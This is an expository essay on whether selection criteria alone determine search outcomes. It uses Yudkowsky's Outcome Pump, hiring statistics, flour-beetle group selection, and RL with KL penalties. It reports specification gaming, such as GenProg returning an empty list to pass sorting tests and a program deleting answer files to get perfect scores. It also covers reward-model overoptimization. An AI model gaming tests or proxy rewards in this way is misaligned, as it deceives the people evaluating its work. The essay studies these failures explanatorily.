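# The Outcome Pump and whether selection criteria alone determine outcomes

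## The claim, and the three parts of any search

The Outcome Pump is an imaginary machine that makes a chosen outcome happen by resetting time until it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described it in 2007 in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It illustrates the more general claim that a powerful enough search returns whatever best satisfies its criterion, however the candidates came about. If the claim is true, anyone who wants to predict what a search will produce need only study the rule it uses to keep or reject candidates.

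Hiring is a kind of search. An employer advertises a job, tests everyone who applies and hires those with the best marks. The *generator* is whatever produces the candidates, which here is everything that affects who applies, such as the wording of the advertisement, the wage and the schools nearby. The *criterion* is the rule or score used to choose among them, here the test. *Selection strength* is how strongly the search favours high scorers, so an employer who hires one applicant in twenty selects more strongly than one who hires one in two. The employer wants good workers, but the test measures only marks, so it is a *proxy*, a measurable criterion that stands in for what the employer wants.

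The claim can mean at least three things. On the *strong reading*, the criterion alone determines the result, and the generator never matters. On the *limit reading*, the generator matters in a weak search, but its influence shrinks to nothing as selection grows without bound. The *practical reading* adds that any search strong enough for very hard tasks is already near that limit. Mathematics can more or less settle the limit reading. The practical reading has the most consequences, and whether it holds depends on the way hard tasks actually get solved.

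The hiring example contradicts the strong reading, because the same test applied with the same severity gives different results for different pools of applicants. In *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, Taylor and Russell (1939) used the normal curve, not records of actual hires, to calculate what share of new workers would be satisfactory. In one case, test scores correlate 0.50 with job performance and the employer hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants. If half of the applicants would be satisfactory workers, 84% of the hires will be. If only 5% of the applicants would be, the figure falls to 19%.

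Their tables give more support to the limit reading. If the employer has a perfect test and hires only the best twentieth of applicants, every hire is satisfactory from either pool. With the 0.50 test, hiring the best twentieth instead of the best tenth raises the share of satisfactory hires from 84% to 88% in the good pool and from 19% to 24% in the poor pool. Under the same normal-curve assumption, she would have to hire only about one in 1.5 million applicants from the poor pool to match the 84% that the good pool gives her at one in ten. In theory, then, enough selection does make up for a poor pool, but no employer sees that many applicants, and a normal curve is unreliable that far out.

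### The selection formula

The same arithmetic underlies all such cases. Before any selection, the generator produces each candidate *x* with some probability *p*(*x*), and these probabilities together form the *base distribution*. The criterion gives each candidate a weight *w*(*x*), larger for candidates it ranks higher. After selection, the probability of a candidate is proportional to its base probability times its weight:

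$$p_{\text{after}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{Z}$$

Here *Z* is the sum of *p*(*x*)*w*(*x*) over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The same multiplication appears in natural selection and in Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) compares the two. The weight is a type's relative fitness in natural selection, and the relative likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis in Bayesian updating.

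A weight can be all or nothing. An employer with a fixed pass mark gives weight 1 to everyone above it and 0 to everyone below, which makes the criterion a filter. A graded weight is more common in work on language models, usually exp(λ*r*(*x*)), where *r* is the candidate's score and λ is the selection strength. At λ = 0 every candidate has weight 1 and nothing changes. As λ grows, small differences in score become enormous differences in weight. (A search that draws several candidates and keeps the best also reweights the base distribution, but there the weight depends on how a candidate ranks against the others.)

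Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small example with five possible outputs, in which the highest-scoring output is also the rarest. Putting those numbers into the formula gives the following probabilities:

| Output | Score | Base probability | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| b | 0.45 | 30% | 17% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
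| c | 0.80 | 16% | 54% | 20% | 0.1% |
| d | 0.92 | 3.5% | 21% | 47% | 11% |
| e | 1.00 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 89% |

The generator still clearly affects the outcome at λ = 20. Output e has the best score, but d is more likely because the generator produced d seven times as often as e. Output e overtakes d at about λ = 24. Beyond that point, e gets nearly all the probability, and all that still matters about the generator is that it gave e a probability above zero. If that probability had been exactly zero, it would have stayed zero when multiplied by any weight.

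The limit reading strictly holds only when the criterion has a single best candidate. If d and e tied for the top score, their weights would be equal at every λ, and their odds would stay at seven to one. Under a pass-or-fail criterion, the generator still determines which of the passing candidates turns up, however strictly the search enforces the pass mark.

### Language models as generators

For decades, the usual generator in an evolutionary computer program was random variation, and everything else was left to the selection criterion. Language models have begun to replace random variation as the generator. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described automated researchers, AI systems that propose training methods and training data intended to improve several safety benchmarks at once. One might expect a language model, unlike random variation, to propose what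 a person would have tried. Whether that expectation is sound depends on what a language model is.

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts. It assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and drawing one token after another produces a passage. During *pretraining*, the first phase of training, developers adjust the model to predict continuations of existing documents, such as books, news articles, code and web forum conversations. Most of this text was written by people, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting it well requires some model of the people who wrote it. For instance, to continue a forum thread accurately, the program has to simulate the participants, including their goals and writing styles. A model with that skill tends to generate what a person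 might have written next, which means its base distribution puts most of its probability on humanlike candidates.

"Humanlike" is broad here. The documents include the words of liars and fictional villains, and a model learns to continue those too. The likeness is also incomplete. Marks and colleagues mention errors that few people who know any mathematics would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. They attribute these errors to the model's limited capabilities, but are unsure how complete their account is. The opening text, or *prompt*, also matters, because the base distribution can differ greatly from one prompt to another.

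The criterion in a search over texts is usually a *scorer*, which is anything that takes a candidate and returns a number. In training, people call this number the *reward*. Some scorers are ordinary programs that check an answer and return 1 or 0. Others, called reward models, are neural networks that developers train to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. A reward model is a proxy for human preference, just as the employer's test is a proxy for good work.

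### Support and reach

The *support* of the base distribution is the set of all candidates to which it gives a probability above zero. A language model's support is vast because the last step of its computation, a function called softmax, turns raw numbers into probabilities and gives every token a probability above zero. As *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes, every finite text that the generation rules permit therefore has positive probability. If a short proof of some open conjecture exists, the support contains it, along with many ingenious and appalling plans. Taken at face value, this fits the limit reading very well, since almost no text is strictly excluded.

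A search's *reach* is much narrower, containing only the candidates that the search can find in practice with the samples and computing power it has. A candidate with probability *q* turns up about once in 1/*q* draws. Output e in the table, at one in 200, has about a 5% chance of appearing in ten draws and a better than 99% chance in a thousand. These probabilities multiply over a long text. If a passage has 100 tokens and the model gives each a one-in-ten chance, the whole passage has a probability of one in 10<sup>100</sup>, and no computer will ever draw it. *The Invisible Leash* describes correct answers of this sort, which are in the support but beyond the search's reach, as "effectively invisible under finite sampling".

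Stricter selection cannot find a candidate that was never sampled. As Wahi points out, the text a search keeps is always one that the model produced, however many it draws. A search can extend its reach by feeding its best candidates back to the generator as material for the next round. Developers can also extend it by training the model on the scores, since each change to the model's parameters, a *weight update*, alters what it generates from then on. This training can raise a text's probability from negligible to noticeable without changing the support.

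To measure how far a distribution has moved from its base, researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If *p* is the base distribution and *q* the new one, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

This is the logarithm of how many times more likely a candidate has become, averaged over candidates from the new distribution. It is zero if nothing has changed, and infinite if the new distribution includes a candidate that had zero probability in the base. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The three selected distributions in the table are 1.0, 2.7 and 4.7 nats from the base, and the distance would level off at 5.3 nats once e had all the probability.

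KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved from its base, but not in which direction. In another of Wahi's examples, one distribution moves 0.280 nats from its base and another moves only 0.013, yet the scorer overrates the second by more (0.40 against 0.15) because it moved towards the single output that the scorer overrates.

The formula also describes the target of a common kind of reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers adjust a model's parameters to raise its expected reward, often minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result is the base distribution times exp(*r*/β), rescaled to add up to one. This is the selection formula with λ = 1/β. Without the penalty, the ideal result puts all its probability on the highest-scoring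 text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. It is the clearest case of the limit reading, although actual training may stop well short of it.

The practical reading depends largely on how far a search has to shift the generator's distribution. If a share *s* of the generator's candidates succeed, a filter that keeps only the successes shifts the distribution by exactly ln(1/*s*) nats, which is 4.6 nats when one candidate in a hundred succeeds and 27.6 when one in a trillion does. On this reading, very hard tasks resemble the one-in-a-trillion case, where the outcome depends almost entirely on selection and the generator's habits have little visible effect. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay from 2022, expresses a similar idea.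 It tells a story in which a language model with no wants of its own becomes part of a dangerous search, and it attributes the danger to the optimization rather than to any motive of the model.

A task is one in a trillion only relative to a particular generator. Random marks on paper almost never amount to a working bridge design, but an engineer's drafts often do, and so might those of a model trained on the work of many engineers. If one draft in ten succeeds, the search needs only 2.3 nats, and most of the generator's habits can survive. They can also survive a much larger distance. Korbak and colleagues describe a filter for a dialogue system that must never curse, which removes strings with curses and leaves the rest in their original proportions. A filter for success likewise preserves the proportions among successful candidates, even at 27.6 nats. The practical reading therefore needs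 tasks at which success is rare even for the best generator available. It also needs either a criterion that keeps ranking candidates after they have passed, or a task at which only one sort of candidate can succeed.

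## The Outcome Pump and the burning building

In the Outcome Pump, the generator is the physical world, with no engineer or language model to propose good ideas. Yudkowsky's device contains a tiny time machine and sensors that detect whether the specified outcome has occurred. If the user specifies heads and then flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. Nobody lives through failed attempts, because in the story's physics a future that ends in a reset is inconsistent and never happens. The pump cannot break the laws of physics. It is not sentient, so it bears its user no ill will.

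The user gives the pump a *future function*, which assigns each outcome a probability of triggering a reset. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, which changes the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In another, a mysterious machine dispenses money, and the user wants as much as possible but doesn't know how much the machine can pay. The user might set a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, so that larger sums are less likely to trigger a reset.

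### The wish and its patches

In the main story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his elderly mother trapped inside. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so he must express his wish through its scanners. He holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, has the pump match it to her whole body, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. Then he presses Enter and looks around for a fire engine or a strong runner. The gas main explodes, and the blast hurls his mother's shattered body into the sky, away from the former centre of the building.

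The pump has an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button, which should rule out anything that would horrify him. He starts to reach for the button, but a flaming beam falls and kills him before he can press it, so the safeguard isn't triggered.

The user might try to patch the wish by adding a near-certain reset for any future in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. That rules out the explosion, but his mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky compares such patching to programming arithmetic one fact at a time, with separate entries for fifteen plus fifteen and fifteen plus sixteen. The user can forbid an event only after foreseeing where it leads and deciding he does not want it. If he keeps adding patches, the wish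 becomes an enormous table of his judgments on every possible path through time.

The wish sounds safe at first because people usually make such requests of other people. Someone who hears "get my mother out of the building" may help or pretend not to hear, but would never think of blowing up the building. In the terms used here, a human helper is a generator that almost never produces that candidate, so the person asking doesn't need to exclude it. Yudkowsky thinks the same habit misled biologists who expected group selection to produce restraint in breeding, when in the laboratory it produced cannibalism.

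### What the essay concludes

The user wanted his mother to go on living, and distance from the building was a proxy for that, but he also cared about more than her survival. Yudkowsky uses a series of variations to show how much the wish leaves out. A rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that leaves her unhurt, and a rescue by a giant purple monster, which would traumatise her, is worse than one by a firefighter. It would be acceptable if the family dog died while fetching help, though better if it lived. He also asks about trading her life for a convicted murderer's, or for every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Each of these questions has at least a better and a worse answer, and which is better depends on a value that the distance function leaves out.

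Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A person's judgements have a finite *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that could produce them all, but he thinks that program would be long. Nobody can tell in advance which values a wish will involve, so the criterion has to contain all of them. A genie with all of its user's values would be safe, but the user would no longer need to make wishes, because the genie would already be acting on what the user should have wished for.

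In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay objecting to people citing it as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, once thought a superintelligent machine would find human values very hard to understand or predict. He calls that reading false and points out that the example is not about an AI. The essay is about how complex human values are, which matters for what someone would have to get a machine to *want*. A machine could predict a man's horror at the explosion and still run a search whose criterion was distance.

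Some readers reply that the future function could be software that judges outcomes roughly as a person would, so nobody would have to write the table of verdicts by hand. This would make a complex criterion much easier to supply, but errors in the criterion could still cause harm, because a strong enough search would favour any disaster that the software happened to rate highly.

### The pump as rejection sampling

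The pump carries out a standard statistical procedure called *rejection sampling*. A program draws a candidate and keeps it with a probability that depends on what it is. Otherwise, it discards the candidate and draws again. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of outcome *x* without the pump, and let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the pump lets *x* stand, which is 1 minus its reset probability. A single attempt then produces *x* and lets it stand with probability *p*(*x*)*a*(*x*). The sum of these products over all outcomes is *A*, the chance that an attempt stands at all. Outcome *x* can arrive on the first attempt, after one reset, after two, and so on, so its final probability is

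$$p(x)a(x)\left[1+(1-A)+(1-A)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{A}$$

This is the selection formula with acceptance probabilities as the weights. For the coin, it gives 0.5 × 0.99 for tails against 0.5 × 0.01 for heads, which is Yudkowsky's ratio of 99 to 1. The pump adds no new outcomes. The gas main could have exploded that day without any wish, and the pump only made the explosion more likely.

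Only the ratios between acceptance probabilities affect the result, because multiplying them all by the same number multiplies *A* by that number too. The reset probabilities in the money example therefore look more extreme than they are, since the pump is only ten times as likely to accept $100 as $10. If the machine pays out $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the user will still get $10 a hundred times as often after selection. With these numbers, Yudkowsky's claim that such a function gives an outcome that tends to be as high as possible is true only if large payouts are not much rarer than small ones. The acceptance probabilities are tiny so that they can keep rising for larger sums. At this rate, they would not reach 100% until the machine paid a billion dollars.

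### A worked example

The essay gives no probabilities for the fire and does not specify how steeply the chance of a reset falls with distance. Both affect how the story ends. Suppose that without the pump there are three possible outcomes:

- The mother stays inside, 5 metres from the centre, with probability 0.98.
- Someone carries her out to 30 metres, with probability 0.0199.
- An explosion throws her 60 metres, with probability 0.0001.

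The simplest wish accepts any outcome that puts her more than 10 metres from the centre and resets all others. Rescue and explosion both qualify, so the odds remain 199 to 1 in favour of rescue, as they would be without the pump. Under the essay's wish, an outcome is more likely to be accepted the farther it takes her from the centre. One way to model this is to make the probability of acceptance proportional to distance raised to a power *b*, where a larger *b* means stronger selection. The explosion takes her twice as far as the rescue, so each increase of 1 in *b* doubles the odds of explosion relative to rescue. Explosion becomes more likely than rescue once 2<sup>*b*</sup> exceeds 199, and the smallest whole number for which this happens is *b* = 8, where 2<sup>*b*</sup> is 256.

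The table gives the results and the average number of attempts the pump needs if it always accepts the 60-metre outcome under the power rules.

| Acceptance rule | Stays inside | Carried out | Thrown out | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 98% | 2.0% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Anything beyond 10 m | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Distance, *b* = 1 | 89% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 11 |
| Distance, *b* = 2 | 57% | 42% | 0.8% | 84 |
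| Distance, *b* = 4 | 3.4% | 89% | 7.2% | 720 |
| Distance, *b* = 8 | under 0.1% | 44% | 56% | 5,600 |
| Distance, *b* = 12 | under 0.1% | 4.6% | 95% | 9,500 |

Up to about *b* = 4, stronger selection raises the mother's chance of rescue from 2% to 89%. Beyond that, her expected distance from the building keeps growing while her chance of rescue falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*, when further selection raises the proxy score but worsens the quality someone wanted. With the gentle slope of the money example, which corresponds to *b* = 1, the story's ending would have about one chance in a thousand. For that ending to be likely, the function would have to be much steeper than the one in the money example, the only graded function for which the essay gives numbers.

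The 10-metre rule does better than any of the power rules, though it doesn't mention life, health or firefighters. The missing information is in the base distribution. In this example, people who leave burning buildings nearly always do so because someone carried them out with care, and a rule that stops ranking outcomes once the mother is outside doesn't change that. Yudkowsky's conclusion that a safe wish must contain a whole morality therefore applies to searches strong enough to override the base distribution. In a weaker search, the rescuers' morality can supply some of what the wish leaves out.

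### The limit of strong selection

The table's last rows approach a limit that does not depend on the particular numbers. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of an outcome, which must be positive, and let acceptance be proportional to *s*(*x*)<sup>*b*</sup>. (With *r* = ln *s* and λ = *b*, this is the exponential weight from the selection formula.) If *x*\* is the best-scoring outcome in the support and *y* is any other, their odds after selection are

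$$\frac{P_b(y)}{P_b(x^*)}=\frac{p(y)}{p(x^*)}\left(\frac{s(y)}{s(x^*)}\right)^{b}$$

The first fraction comes from the generator and does not change with *b*. If *y* scores lower than *x*\*, the second fraction is less than 1, so as it is raised to higher powers, the result approaches zero. With finitely many outcomes, the combined probability of all the lower-scoring ones also approaches zero. If *y* ties with *x*\*, the second fraction stays at 1. In the limit, all the probability is on the top-scoring outcomes in the support, and the base distribution only determines how that probability is divided among them.

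How strong the selection must be depends on the logarithm of the odds it has to overcome. Suppose that after an explosion the user manages to press the regret button 999 times in 1,000, and that in the remaining case debris kills him first. The button cuts the probability of an explosion from one in ten thousand to one in ten million. The odds of rescue over explosion rise from 199 to 199,000, so for any *b* from 8 to 17 the button makes rescue the likelier outcome and may well save her life. From *b* = 18 on, the explosion is likelier again, and it now nearly always kills the user too.

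In that case, the user can raise *b* from 8 to 18 just by entering a different number, but the pump then needs about 5.7 million attempts on average instead of about 13,000. A real search would have to carry out all of them, whereas the pump's failed attempts never happen.

The limit also depends on outcomes that nobody thought to list. Suppose the example also includes a scanner fault, with a probability of one in a million, that leaves the mother where she is but reports that she is 6 kilometres away. At *b* = 2 the fault is already the most likely outcome, at 46%. At *b* = 3 its probability is 99.7%, and neither the rescue nor the explosion is likely. The pump acts on what its sensors report, so the best-scoring outcome in the support may be a sensor fault.

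If there is no best outcome, the probability never settles on any one outcome. Yudkowsky notes that a nuclear weapon would move the mother even farther than a gas explosion, and that a more powerful genie might fling her out of the Solar System. With enough such possibilities, each increase in *b* could shift the probability to a rarer outcome that puts her farther away.

### Are only improbable wishes unsafe?

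Some commenters on the essay think it exaggerates the danger. They argue that people get out of burning buildings far more often than explosions hurl them out, so the pump will cause an explosion only if the future function strongly favours one. They conclude that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. One commenter compares two future functions. The first requires the mother to be 100 metres away in five seconds and resets 99.9999% of the futures in which she is not. The second allows twenty minutes and resets 99.9% of the failures. The first may well cause something bizarre, since no rescuer can carry anyone at 72 kilometres an hour, while the second probably saves her.

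The arithmetic supports much of this. A filter that accepts a share *s* of all futures can multiply the probability of any disaster by at most 1/*s*. The 10-metre rule accepts one future in 50, so it can raise the chance of an explosion from 0.01% to at most 0.5%. A filter that resets only 99.9% of failures has a further advantage, because it can improve the odds of success against failure by at most a factor of 1,000. Suppose rescue has one chance in a hundred million and an explosion one in a million. A filter that resets every failure would produce the explosion 100 times as often as the rescue. The looser filter would leave the mother inside 99.9% of the time, which does not help her but adds little danger.

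A high prior probability does not make a wish safe, however. If a quarter of the people who leave a certain kind of burning building do so by falling from a window, a filter for "outside" gives the mother a one-in-four chance of a fall, however common it is to get out. A rare outcome can also be harmless. Forty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a trillion and would hurt nobody, but asking for them is dangerous because other rare events can also satisfy the sensors. If a sensor has one chance in a million of wrongly reporting forty heads, the pump will produce that error about a million times as often as the forty heads. A wish is safe when the harmless ways of satisfying it are much more probable than all the harmful and faulty ways together. Very improbable wishes often fail that test, because almost any accident is at least comparably probable.

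The objection also depends on which probabilities the pump uses. A bystander might give rescue a 2% chance because a fire engine is nearby in one fire out of fifty. But when the user presses Enter, an engine is either nearby or not. If none is, and the pump resets time only to that moment, it cannot bring one from across the city within two minutes. It can use only the chance events that remain, such as the movement of gas and flame, or small disturbances in somebody's brain. The probability of rescue could then be far below 2%, perhaps below that of an explosion. If physics were deterministic, an exact reset would lead to the same future every time, and even the coin example would fail.

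The essay leaves this open. Yudkowsky allows that with a powerful enough pump, aliens might turn up by coincidence at the right moment. As a commenter noted, those aliens would have had to set out long before anyone pressed Enter. That suggests a pump that selects among all the histories consistent with what the user has observed, and in most of those histories the usual rates of rescue would apply. If the pump can select only among last-minute random physical events, the likely outcome is less clear. Commenters disagree over whether tiny disturbances could more easily cause an explosion or change a firefighter's mind.

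One of them concludes that if the pump draws its outcomes from a bizarre, inhuman distribution, then a bizarre result is partly the fault of the distribution, and the story no longer shows that the wish alone was to blame. The reply in the same discussion was that physics is itself an inhuman distribution. Both points seem right. Physics produces many futures regardless of whether anyone would approve of them, and the same careless wish would be much safer with a generator that seldom produced terrible ones.

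### When the pump breaks

The pump has one limit of its own. If the user asks for something too unlikely, Yudkowsky writes, the time machine will suffer a spontaneous mechanical failure before it happens. A failure stops the resets, so whatever happened on that attempt stands. If the device fails with probability *f* on each attempt and accepts an outcome with probability *A* when it works, the chance that a wish ends in failure is

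$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)A}$$

A failure is unlikely when *A* is much larger than *f*, and almost certain when *A* is much smaller. If the pump breaks once in a thousand attempts, the 10-metre rule will end in a breakdown about 5% of the time. With *b* = 8, the figure is 85%, and the mother most likely remains in the fire. However large *b* becomes, the chance of an explosion never exceeds about 9%. This unreliability limits selection strength, and it affects the extreme wishes far more than the moderate one. The same pump would be useless with the settings in the money example, which accept only one $100 payout in ten million.

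One commenter proposed deliberately building in a limit of this sort. The user wishes only that he will press a button marked "satisfied", and resolves to press it if he is pleased with the outcome or if a die lands on six several times in a row. Eight sixes in a row, for example, have a probability of about one in 1.7 million, so the pump will almost always produce them rather than a much less likely outcome that pleases him. His mother would then still be in the building, but the gas main probably would not have exploded.

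## Selection on blind variation: flour beetles and simulated organisms

The comparison with group selection in Yudkowsky's essay refers to a real dispute among biologists and an actual experiment. In *group selection*, whole populations compete, and some die out while others grow and found new ones. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* credits the classical theory to the zoologist Wynne-Edwards, who proposed it to explain cooperation. According to the theory, animals that breed without limit may exhaust their food and die out, while a population whose members hold back survives. Group selection should therefore favour restraint in breeding.

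But individuals also compete within each population. An animal that holds back leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that doesn't, so restraint becomes rarer in every population even if the restrained populations last longer. Selection among populations works best when they are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange migrants and die out completely when they fail. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare in nature for the theory to explain cooperation, though some still defend it. Experimenters can create these conditions in a laboratory, where, as Bashey and Lively (2009) point out, they define exactly what counts as success for a group.

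### The beetle experiment

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) selected among separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* every 37 days, based on their number of adults. In one treatment the largest populations became the parents of the next generation, and in another the smallest did. In a control series he did not select among populations, so only individuals competed.

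After nine intervals, or about eleven months, the control populations had fallen from an average of over 200 adults to about 50. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports final averages of 178 beetles in the lines selected for large population size and 20 in those selected for small population size. Compared with the controls, both treatments changed population size in the chosen direction. But the large populations were no larger than the controls had been at the start. Selection for large population size had mostly prevented a decline that competition among individuals would otherwise have caused.

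The candidates in this search are whole populations, and the criterion is the number of adults. The generator is whatever makes populations differ before the count, such as which beetles founded each one, which genes they carried and which left the most offspring in the 37 days. It therefore includes competition among individuals, which the experimenter did not control.

### How the small populations stayed small

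In Yudkowsky's retelling, the result was cannibalism, "especially of immature females". He says it is obvious in hindsight that cannibals will outreproduce beetles that give up chances to breed. Flour beetles eat eggs and larvae of their own species, and a beetle that eats another's eggs gets a meal and removes some of its offspring's rivals.

The reasoning is sound as arithmetic. When the same selection acts in every generation and nothing else changes, its weights multiply, so after *t* generations the share of type *x* is

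$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,w(x)^t$$

Suppose a tenth of the beetles eat eggs, and each leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as a beetle that breeds with restraint. After nine generations, the ratio of egg-eaters to restrained breeders has grown by a factor of 1.5<sup>9</sup>, or about 38, and egg-eaters make up 81% of the population.

Wade's measurements support only part of this story. He compared the lines on nine traits, including cannibalism, fecundity (how many eggs a female lays) and development time. On average, adults in the small populations ate fewer eggs and larvae than adults in the controls. The small populations' averages were as good as or better than the controls' on every trait that should have made them larger, yet they had far fewer adults. Wade explained this by looking at the small populations individually. They differed significantly from one another on five of the nine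 traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs, so they were small for different reasons that didn't show up in the averages.

So cannibalism evolved, but only in some of the lines. A ScienceBlog report on a 2026 review that Wade co-wrote also mentions egg cannibalism in the small-group treatments. The detail about females seems to be a mistake. Readers of the essay who checked the 1976 paper found no mention of it. One of them noted that if adults in some lines had eaten mostly females, the sex ratio should have varied between lines, which it apparently did not.

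The essay also leaves out the lines that laid fewer eggs, which came closer to what the group selectionists had predicted. Low fertility isn't necessarily restraint, and those beetles may just have been less healthy, but their populations stayed small without extra cannibalism.

The experiment did not show that group selection fails. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that selection among groups had been effective in every one. In Yudkowsky's essay, the group selectionists' error was to infer how populations would stay small from the criterion that selected small ones. A count of adults does not distinguish a population whose members breed little from one whose members eat each other's eggs. Yudkowsky expects cannibals because they outbreed their neighbours.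 That is a fact about the generator, so his example depends on knowing something about the generator as well as the criterion.

Garland, Kelly and colleagues (2010), in *How to run far*, looked for multiple solutions in mice after 43 generations of selection for voluntary wheel running. A mouse can cover more distance by running faster or for longer, and a score that counts only distance rewards both.

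### When selection lowers its own score

Sometimes the selection criterion does not even determine whether the selected trait increases. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) describes experiments in which selecting individual plants for large leaf area produced plants with smaller leaves. Similarly, selecting individual beetles that emigrated quickly produced lines that emigrated less. The review connects these reversals to the fact that the selected traits involved interactions among individuals.

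A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that each plant inherits a tendency *g* to grow at its neighbours' expense, and that its leaf area is

$$z = a + g - c\,\bar g$$

where *a* is a constant, *ḡ* is the average tendency among its neighbours, and *c* measures how much their growth harms it. A breeder who keeps the plants with the largest leaves will tend to keep plants with high *g*. If the average *g* in the next generation rises by Δ, each plant gains Δ from its own growth but loses *c*Δ to its neighbours. Average leaf area therefore changes by (1 − *c*)Δ, which is negative whenever *c* is greater than 1. Selecting whole plots by their average leaf area avoids the problem, because the best plots are then the ones whose plants harm each other least.

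The simplest form of the selection formula gives each candidate a fixed score. In these experiments, a candidate's score also depended on which others were present, so a plant could win in one generation and leave descendants that did worse in the next. Predicting even the score, let alone how a plant would achieve it, required some knowledge of the plants.

### Simulated creatures

Computer experiments make the criterion easier to inspect because the experimenter has to write it down. In *digital evolution*, a program copies candidates with random changes, scores them using a *fitness function*, and gives the high scorers more offspring. The variation is blind because the program makes each change without regard to whether it will help.

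*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of such experiments from the people who ran them. One comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. He wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored them by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall and rigid, and moved by falling over. Some also somersaulted to go further.

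Blind variation would produce these creatures before walkers because a single change can improve them. When a rigid tower topples, its centre moves sideways by about half its height, so a tower 10 metres tall would average about half a metre per second over the ten seconds, and a taller one would be faster. A random change that lengthens a block therefore raises the score immediately. Walking requires limbs and a controller that work together, and half of that arrangement may not raise the score at all. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

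Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping, first scoring creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that never moved. As with the beetles, the same criterion led to different means in different runs. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which should have ruled out towers. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole and tipped over head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

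A third case is GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by evolving changes to it and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, each program's score depended on how well its output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received perfect scores.

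Lehman and colleagues note that people had written such tests with human programmers in mind. A programmer is unlikely to submit a sort that returns nothing, just as a rescuer would never think of blowing up the building. The same tests could therefore be adequate for one source of programs and useless for another. Nobody in this case gave programmers the task for comparison, but most would probably have repaired the sort.

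The collection includes many other failures of this kind:

| Task | What earned a high score | What researchers wanted | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens design | Good optical performance | A usable set of lenses | A design with one lens over 20 metres thick |
| Carbon structures | Low energy in a physics model | A new molecule shaped like a buckyball | All the atoms at a single point |
| Underground mapping | A good match with echoes from explosions | A plausible arrangement of rock | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks |
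| Foraging | Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that learn which items are poisonous | Networks that ate every second item, since food and poison alternated |
| Five-in-a-row on an endless board | Winning games | Skilful play | Moves so distant that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed |

An expert would have immediately rejected the lens, the carbon atoms and the piles of rock. The experts who chose the scores failed to rule out these possibilities because they had never thought of them, much as the user of the Outcome Pump never thought of the gas main.

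The faulty scanner in the burning-building example has counterparts here. In another of Sims's experiments, the simulator calculated motion in small steps, and errors accumulated when a body part moved quickly. Creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies gained energy from these errors and swam at impossible speeds. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The winning robots had only a few cells, so parts of them sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed those parts back up, and the robots vibrated across the ground.

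### How often patches work

In Yudkowsky's essay, patching the wish only leads to another disaster, but in digital evolution, patches sometimes worked. After researchers changed the scores or forbade certain behaviour, GenProg produced improved programs and Sims's creatures evolved more natural ways of moving. The foraging problem disappeared when the researchers presented the items in random order. The physicists working on carbon corrected their model so that atoms could not overlap, but the new result broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

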